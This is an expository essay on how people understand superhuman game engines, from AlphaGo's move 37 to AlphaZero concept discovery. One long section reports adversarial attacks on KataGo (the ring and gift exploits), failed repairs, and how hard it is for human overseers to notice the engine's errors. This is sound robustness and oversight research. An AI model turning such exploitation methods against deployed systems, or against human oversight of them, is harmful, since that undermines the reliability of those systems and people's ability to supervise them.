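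Kierulf's explanation is a real one, but it relies on the game's outcome, and not everyone gave move 37 so much credit. The Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on Lee's mistakes near the end, when he had only a minute for each move. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37, and concludes that the move was a psychological blow but did not win the game by itself. AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage over the last quarter of the game. The essay asks who, apart from AlphaGo, could check the human commentators.

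Later explanations did rely on engines. AI Sensei, a website for reviewing games, published *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), an analysis by KataGo, an open-source engine that had learned mainly by self-play. KataGo would have played the same shoulder hit after one exchange of moves. Fan's official commentary on the fifth game, in *Renewal*, draws on AlphaGo's win rates and recommended lines as well as the analysis of two top professionals. So although people can say what move 37 was for, their confidence that it was good comes largely from engines.

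Google put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. This often-repeated estimate measures how surprising the move was but not its quality, since a terrible move could easily have the same probability.

A swap test of this admiration would need a fifth-line shoulder hit that fails. AlphaGo's move 48 in game five is a rough substitute. To Redmond, it looked like a mistake similar to the one that had lost AlphaGo the fourth game, but Google wrote in its diary that it might have been "a creative and effective new move". AlphaGo's win didn't settle the question, and professionals had trouble telling whether to admire such an odd move by a superhuman engine.

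### Move 78

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game four. Then Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between black stones near the centre, and AlphaGo replied badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said the mistake came at move 79. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes him explaining that the network still put AlphaGo's chances of winning at around 70 per cent then, and that this estimate fell sharply only at move 87. Lee won after 180 moves.

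Redmond called Lee Sedol's move 78 "really brilliant", and the Chinese champion Gu Li reportedly called it divine. But in a forum thread that day, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), participants noted that two professionals commenting on the game could not make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. One participant asked whether the move was god-like or a brilliant bluff. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that by the next day Redmond was convinced the move didn't work. It had somehow led AlphaGo into a fatal mistake, which DeepMind's team was still trying to understand.

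If Redmond's second opinion is right, the evening of game four came close to a swap test, because a strong player had made an unsound move and won, and people admired the move much as they had admired move 37. The two professionals who looked for the reason it worked and reported finding none came closer to passing the test than the others did.

AlphaGo's search may partly explain its error. AlphaGo had given the wedge a probability below 1 in 10,000, so, as Uberdude pointed out in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, it would have examined few continuations containing the move before Lee played it. That left little earlier analysis to reuse when choosing a reply. This doesn't fully explain the mistake, because AlphaGo could still search after Lee played the wedge.

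It's unclear whether Lee foresaw the error or only provoked it. To foresee it, he would have had to expect AlphaGo in particular to answer wrongly. There is some evidence that he was learning how it played. A Korean commentator thought Lee made a few unusual moves late in game three to learn more about AlphaGo, and another, Song Taegon, said after game four that Lee could now read it better. But Lee lost game five two days later, so he apparently hadn't found a weakness he could exploit at will.

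Lee may also have played the move without predicting AlphaGo's mistake. He was probably losing, which gave him good reason to complicate the game. If quiet moves lose anyway, a player gives up little by trying a move that fails against the best reply, and needn't know where the opponent will go wrong. Provocation therefore seems better supported than foresight, although one game cannot rule out foresight. A written prediction of the mistake, made before move 79, would have been strong evidence for foresight, and so would a second error of the same kind. But Lee remained the only person to beat AlphaGo in its 74 official games, according to Wikipedia. AlphaGo's makers couldn't predict its play in detail either. In Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, one of them says that they have no idea what moves it will come up with.

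### Seventy-one years of professional moves

The match changed what professionals were willing to try. Song said that people had begun to rethink moves they used to consider bad, and Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion quoted by DeepMind (2017), said that no move was impossible any more. Another Korean commentator, Kim Seongryong, felt that his Go had improved within a week. Self-ratings are a poor guide to understanding, so researchers have looked for improvement in the moves professionals play.

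The largest study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. The researchers had KataGo choose its own move in every position, simulating 10,000 game patterns for each decision, or 58 billion in all. They scored each professional's move by subtracting the difference between KataGo's estimated win rates for the two moves from 100. If KataGo gives its own move a 55 per cent chance of winning and the professional's move 52, the professional's move scores 97.

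Decision quality changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose clearly after 2016–17. For most moves, the gain was about 0.6 percentage points of winning chances, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if only one of two evenly matched players had improved this much, the gains would add up to roughly 18 percentage points by the engine's estimate.

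The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so games with earlier new moves score higher, and a game whose first new move is move 10 scores 50. Novelty tends to fall over time because the stock of known sequences grows, but it rose sharply after superhuman engines arrived.

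These novel moves also improved more than the others. Before 2016 they were about 0.61 points worse than other moves, and afterwards only about 0.09 points worse. In total, they improved by about 1.1 points. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged players to abandon tradition, and that this may have improved their decisions. But the novel moves must contribute little directly. If each game supplies 60 moves and one of them counts as novel, that move accounts for only about 3 per cent of the overall gain across all moves. An early departure from tradition might still lead to better decisions later in the game, but the comparison doesn't measure that.

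### Memorisation

Professionals might have improved by memorizing the engine's moves. That would not count as reproduction, which has to carry over to similar new positions.

Shin and colleagues tested this explanation on moves 21 to 60. By move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer match any earlier game, so a player is very unlikely to have memorised the best move for the whole position. If memorisation explained the gain, it should appear only in the first 20 moves. They report that quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, but they do not report a rise in moves 51 to 60.

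But new positions can contain familiar parts. Go players learn long standard sequences for the corners, and two corners that a player knows by heart can occur together on a board nobody has seen before. The test is therefore evidence against players memorising whole openings, but not against them memorising local patterns.

In another test, the researchers left out the roughly 40 per cent of professional moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found that the remaining moves had also improved. Players may still have memorised some of these from other engines whose choices differed from KataGo's. The researchers also examined replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's preferred line, where having memorised the main line would not help. Those replies improved too, although players may have studied the best answers to common departures.

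The researchers applied similar tests to novelty. Novel moves came earlier in games even when they differed from KataGo's choice. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 engine moves to the database and dated them just before superhuman engines appeared, so that a move copied from those engine games would no longer count as new.

Together, the tests support the researchers' conclusion that memorisation cannot be the only explanation. Professionals learned something they could apply to positions they hadn't studied, at least ones close to those they had. It is less clear how far this learning extended, but the other two studies suggest that it didn't extend far into the game.

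### Seeing the moves or using the engine

AlphaGo's games were public, but professionals could not ask it why it had made a move or what it would do in another position. This changed in October 2017 with the release of Leela Zero, an open-source engine, and of tools built around it. These let players enter any position and see several candidate moves, the estimated winning chances after each, the likely continuation, and how much worse other moves would be.

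*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release to separate the effect of seeing an AI's games from the effect of using AI tools. The study collected 1.3 million moves that 357 Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020, and used Leela Zero to calculate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with Leela Zero's own choice. The average loss was about 3.5 percentage points. It barely changed after professionals had seen AlphaGo's games, so if Kim Seongryong's play improved in that first week, there is little sign that his colleagues' play did too. The average loss fell markedly once professionals could use the tools.

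The researchers used conscripted South Korean players as a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and conscripts had neither the time nor the computers to study with an engine. Players who were serving when the engines arrived showed no significant improvement. After the open-source tools were released, players who were not serving reduced their average loss by 0.28 points more than those who were. The researchers also checked players who served in 2015 and found no sign that military service itself made moves worse.

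When only AlphaGo's games were available, the corresponding estimate was a gain of 0.08 points. Its 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of about 0.19 to a gain of about 0.34, so it can't be distinguished from either zero or 0.28. The comparison with conscripts therefore shows that access to the tools helped, but it doesn't show that seeing the moves alone was useless. The evidence for a difference between the two periods comes more from the trend among all the players, which was nearly flat before the tools and fell afterwards.

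Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning rather than its actions, and so that explainability matters. But the improvement could also have come from fast, accurate feedback, as when a marksman learns by seeing where each shot lands. DeepMind had published a limited number of games, whereas professionals could use Leela Zero to analyze millions of positions, including every mistake in their own last game. Its output was numbers and sequences of moves, with no reasons in words.

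The improvement also appeared only in the first 50 moves. Professionals showed no measurable gain between moves 51 and 140, where their losses were largest. AlphaGo's mistake against Lee, at move 79, was in this range.

### Fewer errors, and who gained most

In a third study, *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) also used Leela Zero to evaluate the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games, played mainly in China, Japan and South Korea from 2015 to 2019. They date the change to February 2017, when Leela, an earlier engine, became available. Before then, each move lowered the player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards the average loss was about 0.76 points smaller, an improvement of 30.5 per cent.

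Choi and colleagues counted a professional's move as an error if Leela Zero's estimate of the player's winning chances dropped by at least ten percentage points from one of their moves to the next. Professionals already made few such errors in the opening, about one every eight games each. After the engine's release, the number of these errors fell by 33.7 per cent, and the size of the worst drop in each game fell by 21.9 per cent.

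Players below the median age of about 27 gained 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than older ones. Weaker professionals gained slightly more than the strongest, with improvements of up to 49 per cent in the bottom tenths of the ranking and up to 45 per cent in the top tenth. Players in China and South Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was intense, improved more than players in Japan. Choi and colleagues had no record of who used an engine, so they used age and country as proxies. They found no improvement after the release of Crazy Stone, a 2015 Go program that was far weaker than the best professionals. This suggests that the strength of the new engines mattered, not just the chance to practise against a computer.

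Professionals also agreed with the engine more often. Among the young, agreement with its first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more than among the old, while the share of moves among its top three choices rose by only 2.5 points more. Young players were therefore partly swapping the engine's second or third choice for its first. This looks like imitation, and it is a reason not to dismiss memorisation in the first 30 moves. The advantage of the young also shrinks as later moves enter the calculation, from 0.20 points over the first 30 moves to 0.05 over the first 180. (Although the paper appeared in 2025, its games end in 2019, so it doesn't show how far professionals agree with current engines.)

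### When the engine is the judge

All three studies score people's moves by how close an engine rates them to its own choice. This is a reasonable way to measure how well people reproduce the engine's play, because the engines are much stronger than any professional and usually right, but it cannot measure how well people spot the engine's errors. Suppose the engine rates a losing move at 70 per cent and the correct move at 60. A professional who sees the flaw and plays the correct move loses ten points, while one who copies the engine's mistake gets a perfect score.

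After AlphaGo answered Lee's wedge with a mistake at move 79, its network still put its chances of winning at around 70 per cent. A study that used AlphaGo as the judge could therefore have counted that reply as a good decision. A stronger engine might correct the score in that position, but its own errors would go unnoticed.

The scores reflect more than agreement with a machine. In the Korean games, the winners' moves lost slightly fewer points on average than the losers' (3.43 against 3.88). Choi and colleagues found that young professionals, who had learned most from the engines, raised their winning rate against older ones from 53.1 to 58.5 per cent. Game results don't depend on an engine's evaluation, so this is good evidence that the young professionals got better at Go. But their opponents were people, who don't make an engine's characteristic mistakes, so they could win without ever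 having found an error in an engine's play.

The way professionals study may discourage them from looking for the engine's mistakes. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said in an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues that players used to replay games together and argue about which moves were errors. He said engines had made that "almost meaningless", because a drop in the player's chance of winning, as estimated by the engine, now identifies the error. This is an efficient way to learn, but it treats every disagreement with the engine as the player's mistake.

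The game records therefore show that professionals reproduced engines' moves, mostly in the opening, but not that they could spot an engine's errors. None of the three studies tested whether professionals could do this, explain an engine's move or predict its next one. Professionals had good reason to trust the engines, but that trust helped to hide a flaw in KataGo that its expert users did not find.

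## The flaw in KataGo that expert users did not find

Go players have used KataGo as an opponent and a tool for analysis since 2019. In 2022 researchers trained a second program solely to beat it, and that program learned to win almost every game against KataGo while playing too badly to beat a novice. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) reports the results. The program's wins depend on a flaw simple enough to explain to a beginner. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the flaw before, and later attempts to remove it failed.

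### A ring of stones

In Go, stones of one colour that sit next to each other along the lines form a group. The empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group and takes its stones off the board. A group in danger can escape by connecting to a safe group, or by capturing some of the stones around it, which gives it new liberties.

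To exploit the flaw, the attacker first places a few stones that look lost. KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties until the whole ring is captured. The ring is usually so large that losing it decides the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside.

The team's Go expert analysed one such game, in which the attacking program played White and KataGo, with 1,600 visits per move, played Black. White's first moves were so poor that KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 White began to build the small group that would end up inside the ring. At move 74 it started to surround Black's stones, which took more than a hundred moves to finish. Until White's move 189, Black could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, with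 moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 it could no longer save the ring.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In 25 of the attacker's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the last real chance to save the ring came earlier, on average 8.4 moves before the capture. A professional who relied on KataGo's estimates to review one of these games would therefore probably blame the wrong move.

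KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network counts liberties by something like walking along the group from stone to stone. On a ring, the walk would return to its starting point and the network would count the same liberties again, making the ring look much safer than it is. Wang and colleagues did not prove this, but they showed that the shape matters. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but did not change the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

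### A program that learned only to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues call the attacking program an adversary, meaning that they trained it only to make one particular system lose. It played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo, whereas self-play would have taught it to play good Go. The researchers trained it only on its own moves from those games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to generate KataGo's replies. The researchers could enter any position into that network and read the output, but the method didn't use the numbers inside it.

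The adversary's network started random and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. The researchers therefore first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games. After the adversary caught up with the strongest version, they gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

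An earlier adversary used a different trick. Players in Go may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. This adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go, and won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched KataGo, which produced an adversary that used the ring.

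Training the ring adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent as much, already won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The finished adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at the same setting. The researchers estimate that KataGo needs only about 128 visits to play better than any person. The adversary won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 at ten million. With so few games, the true rate at ten million could be anywhere from about 58 to 83 per cent. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on high-end home hardware.

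More search helps. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made a mistake with 1,600. But those positions came from a weaker version of the adversary, and the finished version's traps took longer to play out. The researchers took five positions from the finished version's wins against KataGo with a million visits, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits on each.

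The adversary is nevertheless a very weak player. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On KGS, an online Go server, it played over 2,300 games in a month and ranked at about the level of a novice. Its search assumed its human opponents would reply as KataGo does, but the researchers doubt that correcting this would have helped much.

### A person learns the attack

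Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a version of KataGo with no connection to the team. Pelrine also won after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start. A professional given nine stones would beat virtually any opponent. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they searched 100,000 visits per move.

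Pelrine's repeated success is much better evidence of foresight than Lee Sedol's single success with the wedge against AlphaGo. Pelrine's plan worked only if KataGo failed to defend the ring in time, and it failed in game after game, in positions neither had seen before. Pelrine could therefore predict a particular kind of error. But nobody asked Pelrine to write the predictions down, or tested whether Pelrine could predict KataGo's ordinary moves.

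Human understanding of the flaw also seems to have carried over to other engines more easily than the adversary's training did. Without further training, the adversary won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, because its search was still based on KataGo's replies instead of theirs. People who understood that the weakness lay in the ring used it to beat both engines, as well as FineArt and Sai. Wang and colleagues don't report how many attempts this took, so the comparison is rough.

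The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to replicate. An amateur may be able to build and capture the ring, but must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. Some later attacks are harder to learn. The website shows Pelrine using one of them to beat a December 2023 KataGo network that played without search. The researchers say that people find this attack difficult and that it needs more precision as the number of visits increases.

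### Three years of expert use

KataGo had been public for about three years when the adversary found the ring. In that time, professionals studied with engines like it, and their openings improved. After the discovery, people needed only weeks to understand the flaw well enough to write training examples for it by hand. Finding the flaw was evidently much harder than understanding it, and Jan Leike expects the same of software bugs.

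Experts missed the flaw partly because rings are very rare in normal play. The attack also requires a player to fall far behind on purpose, which nobody would do without already suspecting the weakness. The adversary was trained only to win and played a million games, far more than any person could. Professionals used KataGo to improve their own play and had no particular reason to search for positions where it failed. Their three years with KataGo show that ordinary expert use is a poor way to find rare errors, but not how well experts would do if they set out to find them.

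Someone may have noticed an engine misjudging a ring before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary. They write only that they were unaware of the weakness themselves, and that nobody knew it could be exploited consistently. Other errors by Go engines were already well known. For example, engines often misread ladders, long diagonal chases across the board that are among the first tactics a beginner learns. Ladders are common, so players have many chances to see an engine get one wrong.

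### Three attempts at repair

In mid-December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08 per cent of its self-play games started from positions with a ring attack under way. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired network, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring attack.

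Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair on later networks, along with two other repairs, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked a KataGo network from December 2023 that had trained on ring positions for a year. A retrained ring adversary won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536.

Another adversary found a different weakness, which it exploits with the gift attack. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to take one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input even marks the moves the rule forbids. Against KataGo at 512 visits, enough for superhuman play, the adversary won 91 per cent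 of its games.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the same ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary against the May network. It won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. Its additional training used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the network, or about 9 per cent if the training of the earlier adversaries it built on is included.

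Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against each adversary it trained on. But the adversary from the final round, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. A separate adversary that had taken no part in the earlier rounds won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the nine rounds made new attacks harder to find.

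The researchers also tried a different type of network. KataGo and most similar engines used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new engine with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it becomes superhuman at 65,536 visits. At that setting, a retrained ring adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games.

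| Network attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, before any repair | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

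The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause, although a deeper transformer might do better. *Beyond the Board*, a summary for general readers by the research group FAR.AI, names self-play as a possible cause. This is plausible because both sides use the same network. If it rates rings as safe, neither side has a reason to attack one, so the games never correct the mistake.

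Understanding an error in KataGo did not guarantee that Wu could fix it. To a person, the variants of the ring attack are so alike that anyone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against all. But Wu could not put that knowledge directly into the network. He could only add examples, and what the network learned from them didn't carry over reliably to new variants. Ladders were easier to fix, because he could write a separate program to read them and feed its results to the network. Hand-written rules can also create weaknesses. The rule against early passing forced KataGo to move in some positions where any move loses stones, and another adversary learned to exploit that.

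Defending against an attack that had already appeared took relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues still think the attacker has the advantage, but suggest that training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually be enough to defend KataGo.

It is uncertain how the newest KataGo networks of 2026 would fare against these attacks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, and KataGo has since added support for transformers. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested lost to the ring attack, so the new design alone is unlikely to fix the flaw. But years of further training on ring positions may have made attacks much harder.

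### Whether KataGo is superhuman

KataGo lost 14 of 15 games to Pelrine and almost every game to a program that novices can beat, so calling it superhuman may seem wrong. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 essay whose title says there are probably no superhuman Go AIs, because strong human players beat the strongest ones.

The usual reply is that an engine's average strength differs from its worst-case strength. Against opponents who simply try to play well, the best engines are far stronger than people. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and KataGo is stronger than ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 512 visits is more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human, an expected score of about 0.97.

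That estimate assumes that each player has a single strength that holds against every opponent. The adversary violates this assumption. It wins 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which by the Elo formula would place it about 620 points above KataGo and therefore far above every human, yet novices beat the adversary. No single scale can fit these results, so anyone who claims that an engine is stronger than people has to specify which opponents the engine will face.

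The dispute is therefore largely about which task KataGo should be judged on. KataGo is superhuman against people who play ordinary Go, but the versions Pelrine played were not superhuman against an expert who knew about the ring. Average strength matters most to a professional who studies openings with KataGo, because rings hardly ever come up there, while worst-case strength matters more when opponents can study a system and choose the situations it faces.

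As Tseng and colleagues' transformer grew stronger during training, it became more vulnerable to the original adversary's ring attack. Wang and colleagues had earlier noticed that a weak early version of KataGo held out better than stronger ones against an attack the adversary used before the ring attack. They think this version did not detect the danger, but played so many needless defensive moves when it was ahead that some happened to save the group.

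KataGo's lead in ordinary games may also be smaller than people assume. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat it two games to one with a two-stone handicap, apparently without using a ring attack. Because of the handicap, this doesn't show that he would win on equal terms.

### Stepping in at the right moment

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard relevant to oversight. They call a system human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over some decisions and deliberately and consistently do much better than the system. None of their repaired engines met this standard. They write that an amateur can find the right move virtually every time against both the ring attack, by capturing the stones inside the ring, and the gift attack, by not giving the two stones away.

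But in this definition an all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over. The standard therefore measures whether people can choose a better move once they know they need one, but not whether they would notice the need themselves. Without such an observer, an amateur watching KataGo would see a winning estimate of over 99 per cent and have little reason to interfere.

Someone who knows about the flaw could watch for rings, but a ring is not always a mistake. The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied ten games that the adversary had lost. All ten contained a ring or something close to one, and in six the adversary never had a clear chance to capture it. A reviewer who stepped in at every ring would raise some false alarms. These would probably do little harm, since KataGo is usually so far ahead by then that it can make an unnecessary defensive move and still win.

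Pelrine's games show that once a program has exposed the flaw, a person can predict one kind of KataGo error and recognize it before the capture. The games don't establish whether people could have found the flaw unaided. Neither research team tested Go professionals on a mix of KataGo's good and bad moves, so we can't tell from this work how well professionals spot the engine's other mistakes.

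## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to four grandmasters

Players who study with an engine see its moves and evaluations, but have to work out the ideas behind them themselves. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford searched the neural network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess engine, for ideas that people might lack. They picked positions that illustrate these ideas and tested whether four of the world's best players could learn from those positions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues published the first results in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. A revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025.

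The researchers call their target M − H, the machine's knowledge (M) minus human knowledge (H), and give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example. M − H includes new ideas and new ways of combining old ones, but not raw computing power, which can also make a machine superhuman. A successful lesson would move an idea out of M − H and into the knowledge that people and machines share.

### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

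Earlier work had shown that people and AlphaZero share many chess ideas. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether familiar chess ideas could be read from these numbers. They used probes, which are simple formulas, such as weighted sums of the activations, fitted to predict a feature of the position. One probe might predict which side has more material, and another whether a player still has both bishops.

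The probes worked for many human concepts. McGrath and colleagues point out in the published version that AlphaZero's training included no human games and did not reward it for playing like a person. Many of the concepts became readable at about the stage of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing quickly.

A probe can find only ideas that researchers already know to look for. McGrath and colleagues also searched for patterns without naming them in advance, and found some that people could interpret, such as which squares the opponent's pieces can reach. But most of the patterns in the later layers remained uninterpreted, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026).

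Human ideas may also be harder to find in a network's later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different grandmaster-level network. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. Schut and colleagues looked for new ideas mainly in AlphaZero's later layers.

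### An idea as a direction

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on to another player or program to help it solve a task. They assume the network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

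To find such a direction without knowing what it stands for, they used AlphaZero's search. For a given position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. If the preferred line follows a plan, the idea behind the plan should be more strongly present along that line than along the rejected ones. The researchers therefore looked for the weights v that

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

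Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line, and v · z is the score. Minimising the sum pushes most of the weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations. (A list of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so the computation also needs a rule to exclude it.)

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 4, 2 and 1 after the preferred move and 1, 2 and 5 after a rejected one. A weight of 1 on the first activation and 0 on the others scores the preferred move at 4 and the rejected one at 1, which satisfies the condition. With thousands of activations, far too many directions satisfy a single comparison. The researchers narrowed them down by adding rejected lines that branch off from the preferred line one move later, two moves later and so on.

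The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They also dropped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero's choice between them might have been arbitrary.

The result is a list of weights without a verbal explanation, so the researchers taught each concept through *prototypes*, positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the inequality for that concept. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off Black's king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across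 the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

Most of the directions found this way are of little use, because they represent ideas people already have or fit only a single position. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated only 75 Elo points higher, which gives it an expected score of about 0.61 per game against the weaker one.

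The researchers then tested whether a weaker network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's test positions. They trained it on some prototypes and counted how often it chose the teacher's move in prototypes it hadn't seen. They also trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned a concept much faster from prototypes, but it also learned more about random positions from prototypes than from the random training, so part of the benefit was unrelated to the particular concept.

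This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The last filter tested for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between people. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if the set from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept's weights more accurately than the set from human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so roughly 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

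A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than the human games in the sample. This doesn't prove that the idea is new to everyone, because a grandmaster may know a plan that players rarely use. Schut and colleagues also accept that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up material for long-term pressure, and that the only new part may be the kind of position where it applies.

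The selection also limits what the study can show about machine knowledge in general. The grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples. If AlphaZero has ideas that neither a weaker program nor a person could learn this way, the filters would have removed them.

### A bishop's detour

Schut and colleagues illustrate one concept with two puzzles that they gave to a grandmaster before any teaching. In the first, the grandmaster, playing White, moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead plays 9.Bg5, where Black can attack the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. Black does so, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. Each side has made one extra move, and the only difference in the position is that Black's pawn is now on h6.

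The difference matters four moves later. After some exchanges, Black moves a knight out of the way of a bishop, which then attacks White's queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up nine points of material for six, and has no immediate attack. But White is better, because Black has castled and the pawn on h6 leaves the king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

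A player who appreciates the sacrifice can say that it depends on that pawn.

In the second puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 and several moves later gives away the pawn in front of its own king. The sacrifice opens lines that favour White, although people learn to keep such pawns where they are. The grandmaster missed this idea as well, but after seeing the solution explained that the queen stops an enemy knight from reaching a good square, protects a pawn and is better placed for the later sacrifice. The grandmaster still called the sacrifice "not natural". These reasons are better evidence that the grandmaster appreciated the idea than praise would be.

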